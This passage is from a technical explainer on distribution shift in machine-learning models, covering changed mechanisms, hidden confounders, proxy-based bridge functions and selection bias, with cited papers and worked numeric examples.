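Researchers do describe the case in the second way. The TableShift paper calls differences in state policy a confounder, and Reddy and colleagues suggest that a state's economic policies may influence both household income and who receives the benefit. An eligibility limit is a confounder only if it also affects income, for example because people keep their earnings down to stay under it. Otherwise it is just another cause of Y. Reddy and colleagues got their suggestion by asking a language model to list possible confounders.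 Their statistical evidence is that P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all differ between environments, but different incomes combined with different rules would also produce that pattern.

*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* defines an intrinsic shift as a change in a variable's distribution given all its causes, including hidden ones. An observed shift is a change in its distribution given only the measured causes, after averaging over the hidden ones. In the paper's example, X = αZ + γW + noise, and Z is unmeasured. If the mean of Z rises from 0 to δ, the average X at any given W rises by αδ. The observed mechanism has shifted, but the intrinsic one has not, because the equation for X has not changed. The same is true of the food-stamp rule when L is unmeasured.

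*Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) adds a third reading by separating physical changes in a mechanism from descriptive ones, where the data come from a region in which the mechanism is flat. In a suburb where everyone earns over $3,000, income would seem to have no effect on food stamps, even though the same rule applies next door.

Whether a mechanism changed depends on which variables the model includes. One can always add an "environment" variable and say that only its value differs. The same applies when Barboza and colleagues say that the graph itself changes. In their case, a new tax starts to affect demand, and the graph gains an arrow from tax to demand. But if the tax used to be zero for everyone, the arrow could have been there all along.

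This narrower distinction is still useful, because once a team fixes its list of variables, whether the mechanism changed has a definite answer. The choice of variables also affects whether the model works in a new state. A variable that only names the state doesn't help in a third state, because the data contain no examples of that value. But a team can look up the third state's limit L, and if it is $1,600, the equation gives a prediction without new outcome records. This works only if the rest of the equation still holds. A state that also tests people's savings would need a new equation or another variable.

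Policies also differ from typical confounders in where they vary. In the earlier marker example, infection varies among the patients of a single hospital, so one hospital's data can show its effect. An income limit is the same for everyone in a state, so seeing its effect requires comparing several states.

### Why unlabelled inputs can look perfectly normal

Outcomes often arrive late, so many teams monitor the inputs instead. Everything they can compute from the inputs, including the model's predictions and confidence, depends only on X. If P(X) hasn't changed, the distributions of these quantities haven't either, even if P(Y|X) has. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that, for models that rank stocks, no monitor that combines input-based error scores can beat chance under a pure change in P(Y|X). In the tests of *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence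 Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), such a change left every proxy measure exactly the same in every time window.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) run the same test on a more elaborate monitor for tabular foundation models. These models train in advance on millions of synthetic tables and can then classify the rows of a new table without further training. The monitor briefly adjusts the model's last layers to try to make it contradict its original predictions on the incoming batch while staying correct on a small labelled set. These two goals conflict when the batch resembles the training data, so if the model achieves both easily, the batch is probably different and the monitor raises an alarm.

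To simulate a pure P(Y|X) change, Nguyen and colleagues swapped the class labels in ten data sets and left the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. They scored the monitor by AUROC, the chance that it rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, where 0.5 is guessing. On nine of the ten data sets, the score stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On Waterbirds, a set of bird images, it was 0.56 with and without the shift, although accuracy dropped by 98 points. The exception was Covertype, where the score rose from 0.57 to 0.79, which they attribute to their sampling having slightly altered the inputs. When they changed the class proportions instead, which does alter the inputs, the monitor scored at least 0.92 on seven of the ten data sets.

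Swapping every label is a much more drastic change than a hospital is likely to see, and the experiment used only two random seeds. But the main result follows mathematically, and smaller changes would be no easier to detect.

Real mechanism changes often shift P(X) as well. Barboza and colleagues prove that a change in the outcome's equation leaves P(X) unchanged if none of the inputs is an effect of the outcome, and may change it otherwise. A new definition of sepsis changes the recorded diagnoses but not patients' heart rates, so it can't be detected from the inputs. Measurement changes are easier to notice. In the examples above, the share of people with a BMI of 30 or more drops from 30% to 24%, and the share of patients on donepezil jumps from 33% to 84%. Monitoring the inputs would catch both changes but wouldn't show how much the risks had changed.

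*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests using surrogate labels from rules of thumb, knowledge bases or other models as a partial substitute for outcomes. These labels help only if their source reflects the change. A second model trained on the same old records will make the same wrong predictions as the first.

### Two standard corrections that don't help

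Importance weighting fails here for the same reason it failed with the two hospitals' heart monitors. It gives all cases with the same inputs the same weight, so the old P(Y|X) doesn't change. In the food-stamp example, reweighting state A's residents can't produce a person who earns $1,700 and receives the benefit.

Reweighting can work if the weights depend on the right variable. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that a team with data from the new clinic could keep donepezil in the model and reweight to the new prescribing policy. In the example above, each prescribed patient's weight is the new prescribing rate divided by the old one, which is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2 for advanced patients and 0.80/0.05 = 16 for early ones. The 330 prescribed patients then count as 360 + 480 = 840, of whom 252 + 48 = 300 become severe, the same as at the new clinic. But the weights depend on neurodegeneration,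 which nobody measured, and only 30 early patients are used to represent 480.

The other standard correction is an invariant predictor, which uses only relationships that hold in every training environment. This is a good idea for dementia, where it would pick the protein and leave out the prescription. It assumes that no environment alters the outcome's own equation, which *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) calls modularity. State food stamp rules do alter that equation unless the income limit is among the inputs. If A and B have the same distribution of incomes, no way of grouping people by income gives the same probabilities in both states, because any group that includes people between the two limits will be more likely to receive food stamps in B.

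*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) concludes that invariance is unattainable when the environment affects the outcome directly, and that modeling the environment's effect can then give better predictions. The paper represents that effect as one added term per environment. This would suit a state where everyone is somewhat more likely to sign up, but it would be a poor fit for an income limit, which affects only people near it.

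### Remedies that match the change

The first step is to find out which equation changed, usually by asking people or reading documents to learn whether a guideline, supplier, form or policy changed around the date the errors began.

If an input's measurement changed, the team can convert the new readings to the old scale. This may require a group of people measured both ways, but sometimes knowing the form of the error is enough. In recordings of the brain's electrical activity, drift in the reference voltage adds nearly the same amount to neighbouring electrodes, so subtracting one electrode's signal from another's, or their average from each, largely removes it. Self-reported BMI is harder to convert because the team can't tell which 60 people under-reported. But if a comparison group shows that a fifth of people with a BMI of 30 or more report one below 30, the team can work out the new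 6.2% risk without waiting for diabetes diagnoses.

If the definition of the outcome changed, the team can apply the new definition to the old records and retrain. For sepsis, this works only if the old records include the organ function tests that the new criteria use. Relabeling is harder for early COVID-19 cases, because a hospital that never tested a patient for the virus can't recover the right label from a pneumonia code.

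If an input depends on a local policy, the team can drop it, as Butler and colleagues recommend for donepezil. The model then loses whatever the input added at the original clinic. Butler and colleagues suggest stress tests to measure how much performance the model would lose under other policies, and say that a small loss may justify keeping the input.

If the process that produces the outcome has changed and nobody can specify the new rule, the team needs new labels. About 100 labelled cases from a group of similar patients are enough to estimate the group's risk to within ten percentage points either way. For the dementia model, those labels take two years to arrive.

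Barboza and colleagues simulated data streams in which the equations changed at intervals, and trained a decision tree on the data as they arrived. After an endogenous drift, the tree's accuracy fell, then recovered as new labels came in. Discarding what the tree had learned whenever errors rose helped in some cases but not in others. The researchers hypothesize that old data do harm when the new relationship contradicts them, but remain useful when the change has only moved the inputs to values the tree hadn't seen.

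It may also be possible to update just one part of a model if, as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds, most shifts change only a few mechanisms. For example, a food-stamp model with separate parts for eligibility and sign-up needs only a new eligibility limit when it is used in another state, provided that eligible people there sign up at the same rate.

### Finding the affected group with SHIFT

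Most models aren't so neatly divided, and a team with new labels may still not know which part to update. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for working this out, called SHIFT, which needs labelled data from both environments and has two stages.

The first stage splits the model's extra errors into a part due to changes in P(X) and a part due to changes in P(Y|X). For each part, it tests whether any subgroup above a minimum size has become worse off by more than a set tolerance, with both limits chosen by the user. There are too many subgroups to test them all, so the method uses some of the data to propose the worst-hit one and the rest to test it. If it used the same data for both, it would keep finding groups that did worse only by chance.

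The second stage searches for a small set of variables, such as age and sex, that explains the shift. For P(Y|X), a set explains the shift if the new risk depends only on the old risk and those variables. A set counts as a possible explanation if the data don't contradict it, so with little data some wrong explanations will pass.

In a simulation with 8,000 cases per environment, where P(Y|X) changed in only one subgroup, SHIFT detected the change in just 56% of runs. Two general-purpose tests did worse, detecting it in 26% and 6% of runs.

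Singh and colleagues then applied a Nebraska model for predicting public health insurance coverage to Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7%. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana data, in which the change in P(Y|X) had cut accuracy by 19.4%, and it identified demographic variables as a possible explanation. The original model's AUROC in Louisiana was 69.2 out of 100. Retraining for everyone on all variables raised this to 73.0, and updating only the demographic part for the affected subgroup raised it to 74.8. The uncertainty ranges for the last two figures overlap, so the narrow update's overall advantage could be due to chance. The stronger argument for the narrow update is that full retraining made the model worse for some people. In the group it hurt most, the fully retrained model's AUROC was 41.8, compared with 66.4 for the narrow update, though both estimates are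 very rough.

SHIFT doesn't show why the relationship differs in Louisiana, because a different state rule and a hidden cause that is more common there would produce the same result. A second case came closer to identifying a cause. A model for predicting which patients will soon be readmitted lost 6.1% of its accuracy between an academic hospital and a safety-net hospital, which serves mainly poorer patients. SHIFT ranked the number of emergency visits as the leading explanation for both the P(X) part and the P(Y|X) part. A measurement change would affect both parts, as in the BMI example. When the team checked, they found that the two hospitals had extracted the number from their records differently. After they corrected this, the test for the P(X) part no longer found a subgroup with a significant loss.

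## Moving confounders: when an unmeasured cause becomes more or less common

The model could also have done worse in Louisiana because a hidden cause is more common there than in Nebraska. The two states would then have the same rules, instruments and definitions, and P(Y|X) would differ only because a different share of people with the same input value have the hidden cause.

### The mixture formula

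Call the hidden variable U and the environment e. We can sort the cases in e with inputs x by their value of U. The probability of the outcome among them is then the average over these groups, each weighted by its share:

P_e(Y|x) = Σ_u P_e(Y|x,u) P_e(u|x)

This holds for any variable U, since it only splits a total into parts. The real assumption is that the outcome depends on x and u in the same way everywhere, which removes one of the subscripts:

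P_e(Y|x) = Σ_u P(Y|x,u) P_e(u|x)

Now only the weights depend on the environment. If P(x|u) is also the same everywhere, Bayes' rule ties the weights to how common each value of U is:

P_e(u|x) = P(x|u) P_e(u) / Σ_v P(x|v) P_e(v)

Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025) start from the same average in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* and conclude that the usual covariate shift and label shift assumptions don't suit it.

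In the marker example, U was a chronic infection that 75% of patients had at the training hospital and 25% at the deployment hospital. When U has two values, subtracting one hospital's formula from the other's leaves a simple product:

change in risk at x = (risk if infected − risk if not) × (change in the infected share at x)

For a high marker this is 0.71 × (−0.42) = −0.30, the fall from 0.80 to 0.50. For a normal marker it is 0.30 × (−0.46) = −0.14. The risk therefore does not change at any input value where the infection does not affect the outcome or where the infected share stays the same.

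The formula gives the risk at a high marker as a weighted average of 0.17 and 0.88, so a change in the infection rate alone cannot move the risk outside that range, though a changed mechanism can.

### Why the other distributions usually move too

The same averaging applies to the inputs and the outcome separately. High markers and the disease are both more common among infected patients, so both are less common where infections are rarer.

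P(X|Y) is also an average, with weights P_e(u|y). It did not move in the marker example only because the numbers were chosen to fit the base-rate explanation too. Suppose the infection also raises the marker in people who stay healthy, so that among 1,000 infected patients, 160 of the 350 healthy ones have a high marker, rather than 70. Then 34% of healthy patients have a high marker at the training hospital and 23% at the deployment hospital. When a genuine confounder moves, P(X|Y) stays the same only by coincidence, so P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) will normally all shift at once.

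### A hidden cause of the outcome alone: who rates the answers

A change in how common U is also shifts P(Y|X) when U influences the outcome but not the inputs. X and U are then independent, so P_e(u|x) = P_e(u) and the formula becomes Σ_u P(Y|x,u) P_e(u). The risk at each input therefore changes with P_e(u), while P(X) stays the same.

The data used to train chatbots are an example. A rater reads two answers to a question and picks the better one, and a model learns to predict the choice. The pair of answers is X and the choice is Y. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything unrecorded about the rater or the situation that affects the choice. In one of its examples, a minority of low-income students care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students who need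 financial help.

Suppose, for illustration, that low-income students prefer an answer that explains the grants 90% of the time, and other students prefer it 30% of the time. If 20% of raters have low incomes, that answer wins 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% of comparisons. If the company then recruits elsewhere and half the raters have low incomes, it wins 60%, so the majority preference reverses even though neither group's preferences have changed.

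Siththaranjan and colleagues mostly study a problem within a single pool of raters. They show that learning from comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the alternatives. Comparisons record which answer each rater prefers, but not by how much. If the grant answer is worth 10 points more than its rival to a low-income student and 1 point less to anyone else, then with 20% low-income raters it is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, yet it loses most comparisons. They propose learning a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that a wide spread reveals disagreement among raters. This helps a company notice that hidden context matters, but not predict what its next pool of raters, or its customers, will look like.

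Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) argue in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that shifts affecting language models have an observable and an unobservable part, and that established corrections deal only with the observable one. In the grant example, a company could reweight the old comparisons until the questions matched the new ones exactly, but the judgments would still come from the old mix of raters. Lin and colleagues add that the omitted variable can distort evaluation as well as training, so a good test score from the old pool doesn't show that the model will do well with the new one.

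If the raters see randomly assigned questions, U affects only Y. Among actual users, low-income students are more likely to ask about grants, so U affects both X and Y and is a confounder in the strict sense.

### A slope that reverses

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the effect with a regression whose slope reverses when someone pools the environments. The equations from one of their simulations show how this can happen:

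X = 0.3U + noise

Y = X − 2U + noise

U has an average of −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. If, for illustration, U and the noise in X both have a standard deviation of 1, the best straight line within either environment has a slope of +0.45. The two lines cross the vertical axis at 3.7 and −3.7, because the environment with more U has larger X and much smaller Y. A single line fitted to all the data also reflects this difference between environments, so its slope is −1.07.

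Now take a new environment where U averages 4, as in one of the paper's tests. A typical case there has X = 1.2 and Y = −6.8. The pooled line predicts −1.3. A model that also has the average X of each environment as an input does much better. From the two training environments it learns approximately

Y = 0.45X − 6.1 × (average X in this environment)

which gives −6.8 in the new environment. It needed no outcomes from there, only enough unlabelled cases to compute an average. The prediction works because the relationships are straight lines, which the model can safely extend, and because U leaves a trace in the average of X.

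An invariant predictor has nothing to find here. No line in X alone fits both training environments, and even predicting a constant fails, since the average Y is 3.4 in one and −3.4 in the other. (The true effect of X on Y in these equations is 1, so the slope of 0.45 is not the causal effect either. It is the right number for predicting Y and the wrong one for deciding whether to change X.)

Reddy and colleagues conclude that, under a hidden confounding shift, models should learn relationships specific to each environment. They support this with a theorem about mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem covers cases where X causes Y or Y causes X, and U causes both. In these cases the terms for the various shifts cancel, so the information a model's predictions carry about the outcome equals the information its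 features carry about the outcome within environments, minus the information lost in the final prediction.

The proof has a gap. It takes two inequalities from the causal graph. When X causes Y, the first is that learning the inputs never increases the information that the environment gives about the outcome, and the second is that learning the outcome never decreases the information that the environment gives about the inputs. The rules of probability allow both only if both are equalities, and the graph does not guarantee either one. The infection example is a counterexample. With equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, the hospital gives 0.073 bits of information about the disease, but only 0.049 bits once we know the marker, whereas the theorem requires the two figures to be equal.

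A weaker form of the advice holds without the theorem. A model that takes the environment as an input can always do at least as well as one that doesn't, provided there is enough data from that environment or some information about how it relates to the others.

### What eight data sets show

The May 2025 version of the paper compares five methods on eight tabular data sets about income, health, schooling and public benefits. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns features for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. VREx penalises differences in error between environments, and group DRO minimises the error in the environment where the model does worst. The other two methods, XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) and an ordinary neural network, minimise the average error on the pooled data.

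| Method | Accuracy, training environments (%) | Accuracy, new environments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 83.6 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 59.7 | 63.1 |

These results support starting with XGBoost rather than an invariance method on tabular data, but they are much weaker evidence about why XGBoost does better. IRM was 14 points behind in the environments it trained on, and it lost less accuracy than XGBoost in new ones (6.3 points against 8.2). This suggests that IRM's main problem is a poor fit, rather than hidden causes becoming more or less common. The figures also come from only five random settings for each method. When Reddy and colleagues tuned three of the methods on five data sets, group DRO came within about a point of the neural network in new environments (79.6% against 80.9%), while IRM stayed at 65.5%.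 On the diabetes data, the standard deviation of IRM's accuracy between runs was 32 points or more, which suggests that some runs failed to train.

XGBoost's win also doesn't match the advice, because XGBoost gets no environment labels and fits one model to all the data, which is hardly an environment-specific predictor. The same group tries to reconcile the two in a follow-up, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026; Abbavaram Gowtham Reddy is the lead author of both papers). They argue that boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, implicitly sorts the data into environments that are stable under hidden confounding. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) comes close to the opposite view, that boosting is so flexible that it fits whatever pattern a confounder leaves in the training data, and so loses accuracy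 when the confounding changes. Both can be true of different data, because trees can separate kinds of case only if the inputs tell them apart. In the slope example, X barely does, so the trees would fit the misleading pooled pattern.

Hidden confounders may not be at work in these data sets. Reddy and colleagues infer them from shifts in all four distributions, but other causes also produce that pattern, as the food-stamp rules showed. Their statistical test only establishes that the differences aren't zero, which is almost always true between large samples of different people. Some of the shifts are especially easy to explain without a hidden cause. The hypertension data, for example, are split into environments by body mass index. Weight affects blood pressure, so P(Y|X) should differ between those groups because of a variable that the researchers measured.

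The estimates themselves have a more basic fault. Total shift splits in two ways, as in the divergences of Maia Polo and colleagues, and mutual information obeys the same chain rule:

I(X;E) + I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y)

Here E is the environment, and I(Y;E|X) measures the shift in P(Y|X). For the hospital readmission data, the May 2025 version gives 0.097 + 2.032 = 2.129 on the left and 0.068 + 0.107 = 0.175 on the right. The 2.032 cannot be correct, because a yes-or-no outcome holds at most one bit. If the other three estimates are sound, the shift in P(Y|X) is 0.078, about a twenty-sixth of the published figure. Seven of the eight data sets have the same problem, with estimates between 1.88 and 2.13. Reddy and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour estimator, which may explain the errors, since such estimators can be very inaccurate on data with many identical values.

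So those numbers don't support the claim that concept shift dominates in these data. Reddy and colleagues' argument that extra variables reduce concept shift relies partly on the same estimates. In the abstract of the January 2026 conference version, they write of "non-causal but informative covariates" instead of "proxies for hidden confounders". The new wording is more careful because a variable can improve predictions without standing in for a hidden cause.

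### Measuring the hidden cause

The most direct remedy is to measure the hidden cause. Both hospitals would test for the infection, and the model would take the result as an input.

The test doesn't have to be perfect. Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues report in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) that a matrix calculation by Greenland and Lash completely removes the confounding when the error rates of a noisy measurement are known. For a test with known sensitivity and specificity, the calculation solves for the true infection rate in each cell of the table.

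Often a team knows U in the training data but won't know it later. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study text classifiers whose training documents come from several sources. In their example, one of two hospitals deliberately collected notes from patients likely to mention substance abuse. The model learns to raise its estimate for notes in that hospital's style, so it overestimates once the hospital switches to ordinary notes. They tested nineteen training methods and found that a simple one, sampling the training notes so that source and outcome are unrelated, still performs strongly. Unlike in the infection example, the outcome rate within a source changes, rather than the share of each source. The sampling method suits both shifts, but a model that ignores the source also loses any correct information the source could have provided.

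Tan and colleagues state plainly that if the confounder is entirely hidden and has no proxy, identifying this kind of shift is mathematically intractable.

### Proxies and a matrix inversion

Suppose neither hospital can test for the infection, but both ask patients whether they have had a fever in the past month. The answer is yes for 70% of infected patients and 20% of the others, though the hospitals don't know these percentages. The answer is a proxy for infection. For the proxy to work, among patients with the same infection status, fever must be equally common at every marker level and at both hospitals.

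Adding a noisy proxy as one more input helps surprisingly little here, because patients with the same marker and proxy values can still differ in the unmeasured cause. Without the proxy, the risk at a high marker falls from 0.80 at the first hospital to 0.50 at the second. With fever as the proxy, the risk falls from 0.86 to 0.70 among high-marker patients with a fever and from 0.70 to 0.35 among those without one. A model from the first hospital would still overstate the average risk of the second hospital's high-marker patients by 0.27, compared with 0.30 without the proxy.

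The alternative is a bridge function, h(x,w), which assigns a number to each answer w so that the numbers average out to the correct risk in every environment:

P_e(Y|x) = Σ_w h(x,w) P_e(w|x)

Among high-marker patients, 64.25% report a fever at the training hospital and 43.05% at the deployment hospital. The hospitals can read these figures off their records, along with the two risks, which gives two equations:

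0.6425 h(yes) + 0.3575 h(no) = 0.80

0.4305 h(yes) + 0.5695 h(no) = 0.50

The solution is h(yes) = 1.306 and h(no) = −0.109, which aren't probabilities. The gap between them is larger than the gap in risk between infected and uninfected patients, by just enough to offset the noise in the proxy. The average of h is 0.7 × 1.306 − 0.3 × 0.109 = 0.88 among infected patients and 0.17 among the others. These are the correct risks, although nobody observed who was infected.

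To see why the same numbers carry over to new hospitals, fix the inputs x and write four arrays:

- r, a row with the risk in each environment.
- a, a row with the risk for each value of U.
- Π, a matrix with the share of each value of U, one column per environment.
- M, a matrix with the frequency of each proxy value, one column per value of U.

The mixture formula says r = aΠ. Since the proxy depends only on U, its frequencies in the environments are MΠ. We observe r and MΠ but none of the arrays they are made of. If M and Π are invertible, then

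h = r (MΠ)⁻¹ = aΠ Π⁻¹ M⁻¹ = a M⁻¹

The hidden shares Π cancel, so h depends only on things that are the same everywhere. A new hospital with an unknown mix π observes proxy frequencies Mπ, and multiplying these by h gives aπ, its true risk. If half of its high-marker patients report a fever, the risk is 0.5 × 1.306 − 0.5 × 0.109 = 0.60.

The earlier estimate for the third hospital used its share of high markers, so it relied on P(X|U) staying the same. The bridge works at a fixed marker level, so it doesn't need that assumption and remains valid for a hospital whose patients have higher markers for some unrelated reason.

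Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues use the same algebra to estimate the causal effect of X on Y in a new environment, where they need only the proxy. They apply it to how a hotel's ranking on a website affects what customers choose. When the proxy has more values than U, or there are more environments, they replace the inverse with a pseudoinverse, its equivalent for matrices that aren't square. By their account, Kuroki and Pearl showed that two proxies can be used to find how the proxy relates to U, Miao and colleagues used bridge functions to extend the approach to continuous variables, and Tsai and colleagues applied it to prediction across several environments.

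### When the inversion fails

The inversion requires the table of proxy frequencies to have rank at least equal to the number of values of U, at every x. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues give a counterexample in which this condition fails and the answer is no longer determined. A matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of rows or columns, so a hidden cause with three values requires a proxy with at least three values and at least three environments with different mixes of those values. Nobody knows how many values a hidden cause has, and the rank of the observed table gives only a lower bound.

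Near-failure is also a practical problem. If fever were only slightly more common among infected patients than uninfected ones (45% versus 40%), the fever rates at the two hospitals would differ by 2 points instead of 21. The solution would still exist, but an error of one percentage point in a new hospital's fever rate would change its estimated risk by 14 points.

For a hidden cause that varies continuously, such as the severity of an illness, the sums become integrals and invertibility becomes a condition called completeness. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, state it in two parts. First, the only function of U that averages to zero for every combination of inputs and environment is the zero function. If another function did, a hidden effect of that shape on the outcome would not show up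 in the data. Second, the proxy must meet a condition that, for discrete variables, means the matrix M of proxy frequencies is invertible, so different mixes of U always produce different proxy frequencies.

Real proxies often break the proxy condition. Rahiminasab and colleagues imagine several drone manufacturers whose build quality affects both design and flight performance. An inspector grades the quality, but gives the same grade to manufacturers whose quality she cannot tell apart. Rahiminasab and colleagues group all values of U that lead to the same distribution of the proxy into one latent equivalent class. The proxy can therefore distinguish only between classes, and its distribution in each environment is a mixture over them.

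Their weaker condition is that the matrix of these classes' shares, with one row per environment and one column per class, has rank equal to the number of classes. This means the environments must mix the classes in sufficiently different ways. They prove that this condition is strictly weaker than the part of completeness about U, since the environments only have to separate the classes and not every value of the hidden cause.

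If the infection in the fever question has two strains, A and B, and each gives 70% of patients a fever, then U has three values (uninfected, A and B) and the proxy has only two, so M has no inverse. But there are only two classes, infected and not infected, and two hospitals with different infected shares satisfy the rank condition.

The rank condition is not enough by itself. Suppose high-marker patients have a risk of 0.98 with strain A and 0.78 with strain B, and both training hospitals have equal numbers of each. If a new hospital has only strain B, half of its high-marker patients may still report a fever, and the bridge still predicts 0.60, but the true risk is 0.54. Rahiminasab and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming what they call compatibility, which requires the differences in U that matter for the outcome to show up as differences between classes. They acknowledge that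 nobody can test this directly, but they suggest an indirect sign. If better proxies or more varied environments raise the rank of the observed data without improving predictions, the proxy may be missing the part of U that matters. Additional environments with outcome data give a firmer check, because with two classes and two hospitals the equations always have a solution, while data from a third hospital may not fit it.

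So the new approach requires less of the proxy but relies more on the environments and on compatibility, which is useful when environments are plentiful and good measurements are expensive. Rahiminasab and colleagues turn it into a method that chooses which proxies to collect. At each step, it asks an expert about the cases that should most reduce the uncertainty of predictions in the target environment. The method had lower squared error than earlier ones, across different sizes of shift, on simulated data and on three partly simulated data sets: images of simple shapes, a study of infant health, and US census data. In the images, the hidden cause was the shape's orientation, which repeats after a full turn and so produces values that a proxy can't separate. Partly simulated data are a fair test of whether the method works as the theory predicts, but they can't show how often real proxies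 and environments meet the conditions. The set-up also includes a small number of labelled cases from the target environment, which many teams won't have.

### One expert for each kind of case

Another approach is to try to recover the hidden groups. A mixture of experts combines several smaller models, with a rule for how much weight each gets on a given case. Prashant and colleagues assign one expert to each value of the hidden cause, so that each learns P(Y|x,u) for its own u. Their method needs only one variable besides X and Y, and doesn't need any inputs from the new environment during training.

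The weights follow from the mixture formula. Since P(x|u) is the same everywhere, the old weight of each expert only needs multiplying by how much commoner its kind of case has become:

P_new(u|x) ∝ P_old(u|x) × P_new(u) / P_old(u)

At the training hospital, three quarters of all patients are infected, as are 88.5% of high-marker patients. At a hospital where half of all patients are infected, the weights become 0.885 × (0.5/0.75) = 0.59 for the infected expert and 0.115 × (0.5/0.25) = 0.23 for the other. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are 0.72 and 0.28, and the combined risk is 0.72 × 0.88 + 0.28 × 0.17 = 0.68. The adjustment changes only the experts' weights and leaves their predictions the same.

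This all depends on finding the right groups. Infinitely many pairs of groups fit the data on X and Y alone, so the additional variable has to identify the real ones. Reddy and colleagues point out that Prashant and colleagues' work also requires the additional variable to be discrete, and that the hidden cause can't take values in the new environment that it never took in training. For example, if a third strain of the infection appears at a hospital, no expert has learned its risk.

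Reddy and colleagues simulated that harder case, with non-linear relationships and a hidden cause U whose values in the new environment lay mostly outside the training range. A model given only X learned one pattern that fit none of the environments. Adding summary statistics of each environment, like the average X in the slope example, improved the predictions, and adding variables that U had caused improved them most. In a linear simulation, the error kept falling as they added up to 20 such variables, each only weakly related to U. It also fell when they made a single one less noisy.

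A team with no proxy and no environment labels can still make an assumption about how the hidden cause affects the inputs. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* assumes that the hidden cause is dense, meaning that it affects many inputs at once. Its influence should then appear in the directions along which the inputs vary most together, so the method makes boosting learn those directions more slowly. But a genuine cause of the outcome can also affect many inputs. If severe illness raises a dozen laboratory values and the model should respond to severity, slower learning in that direction suppresses the signal along with the confounding.

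## Selection bias: when who gets into the data depends on the outcome

Two hospitals can share every mechanism and have the same hidden causes in the same proportions, and a model can still learn the wrong risks, because the records may leave people out. Let S be 1 for a case that enters the data and 0 for a case that does not. A model trained on the data learns P(Y|X,S=1), but anyone who applies it to the whole population needs P(Y|X). The definition of conditional probability connects the two:

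P(Y|X,S=1) = P(Y,S=1|X) / P(S=1|X) = P(Y|X) × P(S=1|X,Y) / P(S=1|X)

The last fraction compares how often cases with this outcome get in with how often all cases with the same inputs do.

Bank loans are a standard example, which Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, use throughout. A bank wants to predict default from income, but it sees defaults only on loans that it issued. Take 1,000 invented low-income applicants, whose bank statements a loan officer reads before deciding:

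| | Applicants | Would default | Received a loan | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady spending | 500 | 50 | 400 | 40 |
| Erratic spending | 500 | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The true default risk at this income is 30%, but the default rate in the loan book is 18%. The formula also gives 18%, because 30% of the applicants who would default received a loan (90 of 300), compared with 50% of all applicants, and 0.30 × 0.30/0.50 = 0.18.

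In odds form the formula is simpler:

odds in the data = odds in the population × P(S=1|X,Y=1) / P(S=1|X,Y=0)

Call the last fraction the inclusion ratio. At any input value where it equals 1, selection leaves P(Y|X) alone.

### Filters that do no harm, and filters that do

If inclusion depends on X alone, the inclusion ratio is 1 everywhere. A bank that lent by lottery and gave people with high incomes better odds would have too few low-income borrowers in its data, but the default rate at each income would still be accurate.

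*Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992) compares two ways of restricting the sample in a study of how education affects income. Leaving out highly educated people still gives the right slope for everyone else, provided the relationship is a straight line, but any prediction for highly educated people then relies on the straight line continuing. Including only people who earn less than $15,000 gives a slope that is too flat, because the highly educated people in the sample are those who earn unusually little for their education. US experiments with income support in the 1970s similarly recruited only poor families.

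Filters on a common effect of X and Y can create a relationship out of nothing, as with the two coins. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 people have a broken bone and 10% have pneumonia, and that the two are unrelated. The hospital admits 75% of those with both, 50% of those with one and 2% of the rest. Among inpatients, 75 of the 525 with a broken bone have pneumonia (14%), compared with 450 of the 612 without one (74%). A model trained on inpatients would treat a broken bone as strong evidence against pneumonia. Outside the hospital the risk is 10% either way. (A filter also disturbs the frequencies of everything upstream of it, which *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* uses to tell it from a hidden cause.)

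### What selected data can reveal on their own

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved exactly when P(Y|X) can be recovered from selected data alone. They add a variable S, representing inclusion in the data, to the causal graph, with arrows from whatever influences inclusion. P(Y|X) is recoverable if any two populations that fit the graph and yield the same selected data must also have the same P(Y|X). This holds if and only if the graph makes S independent of Y given X.

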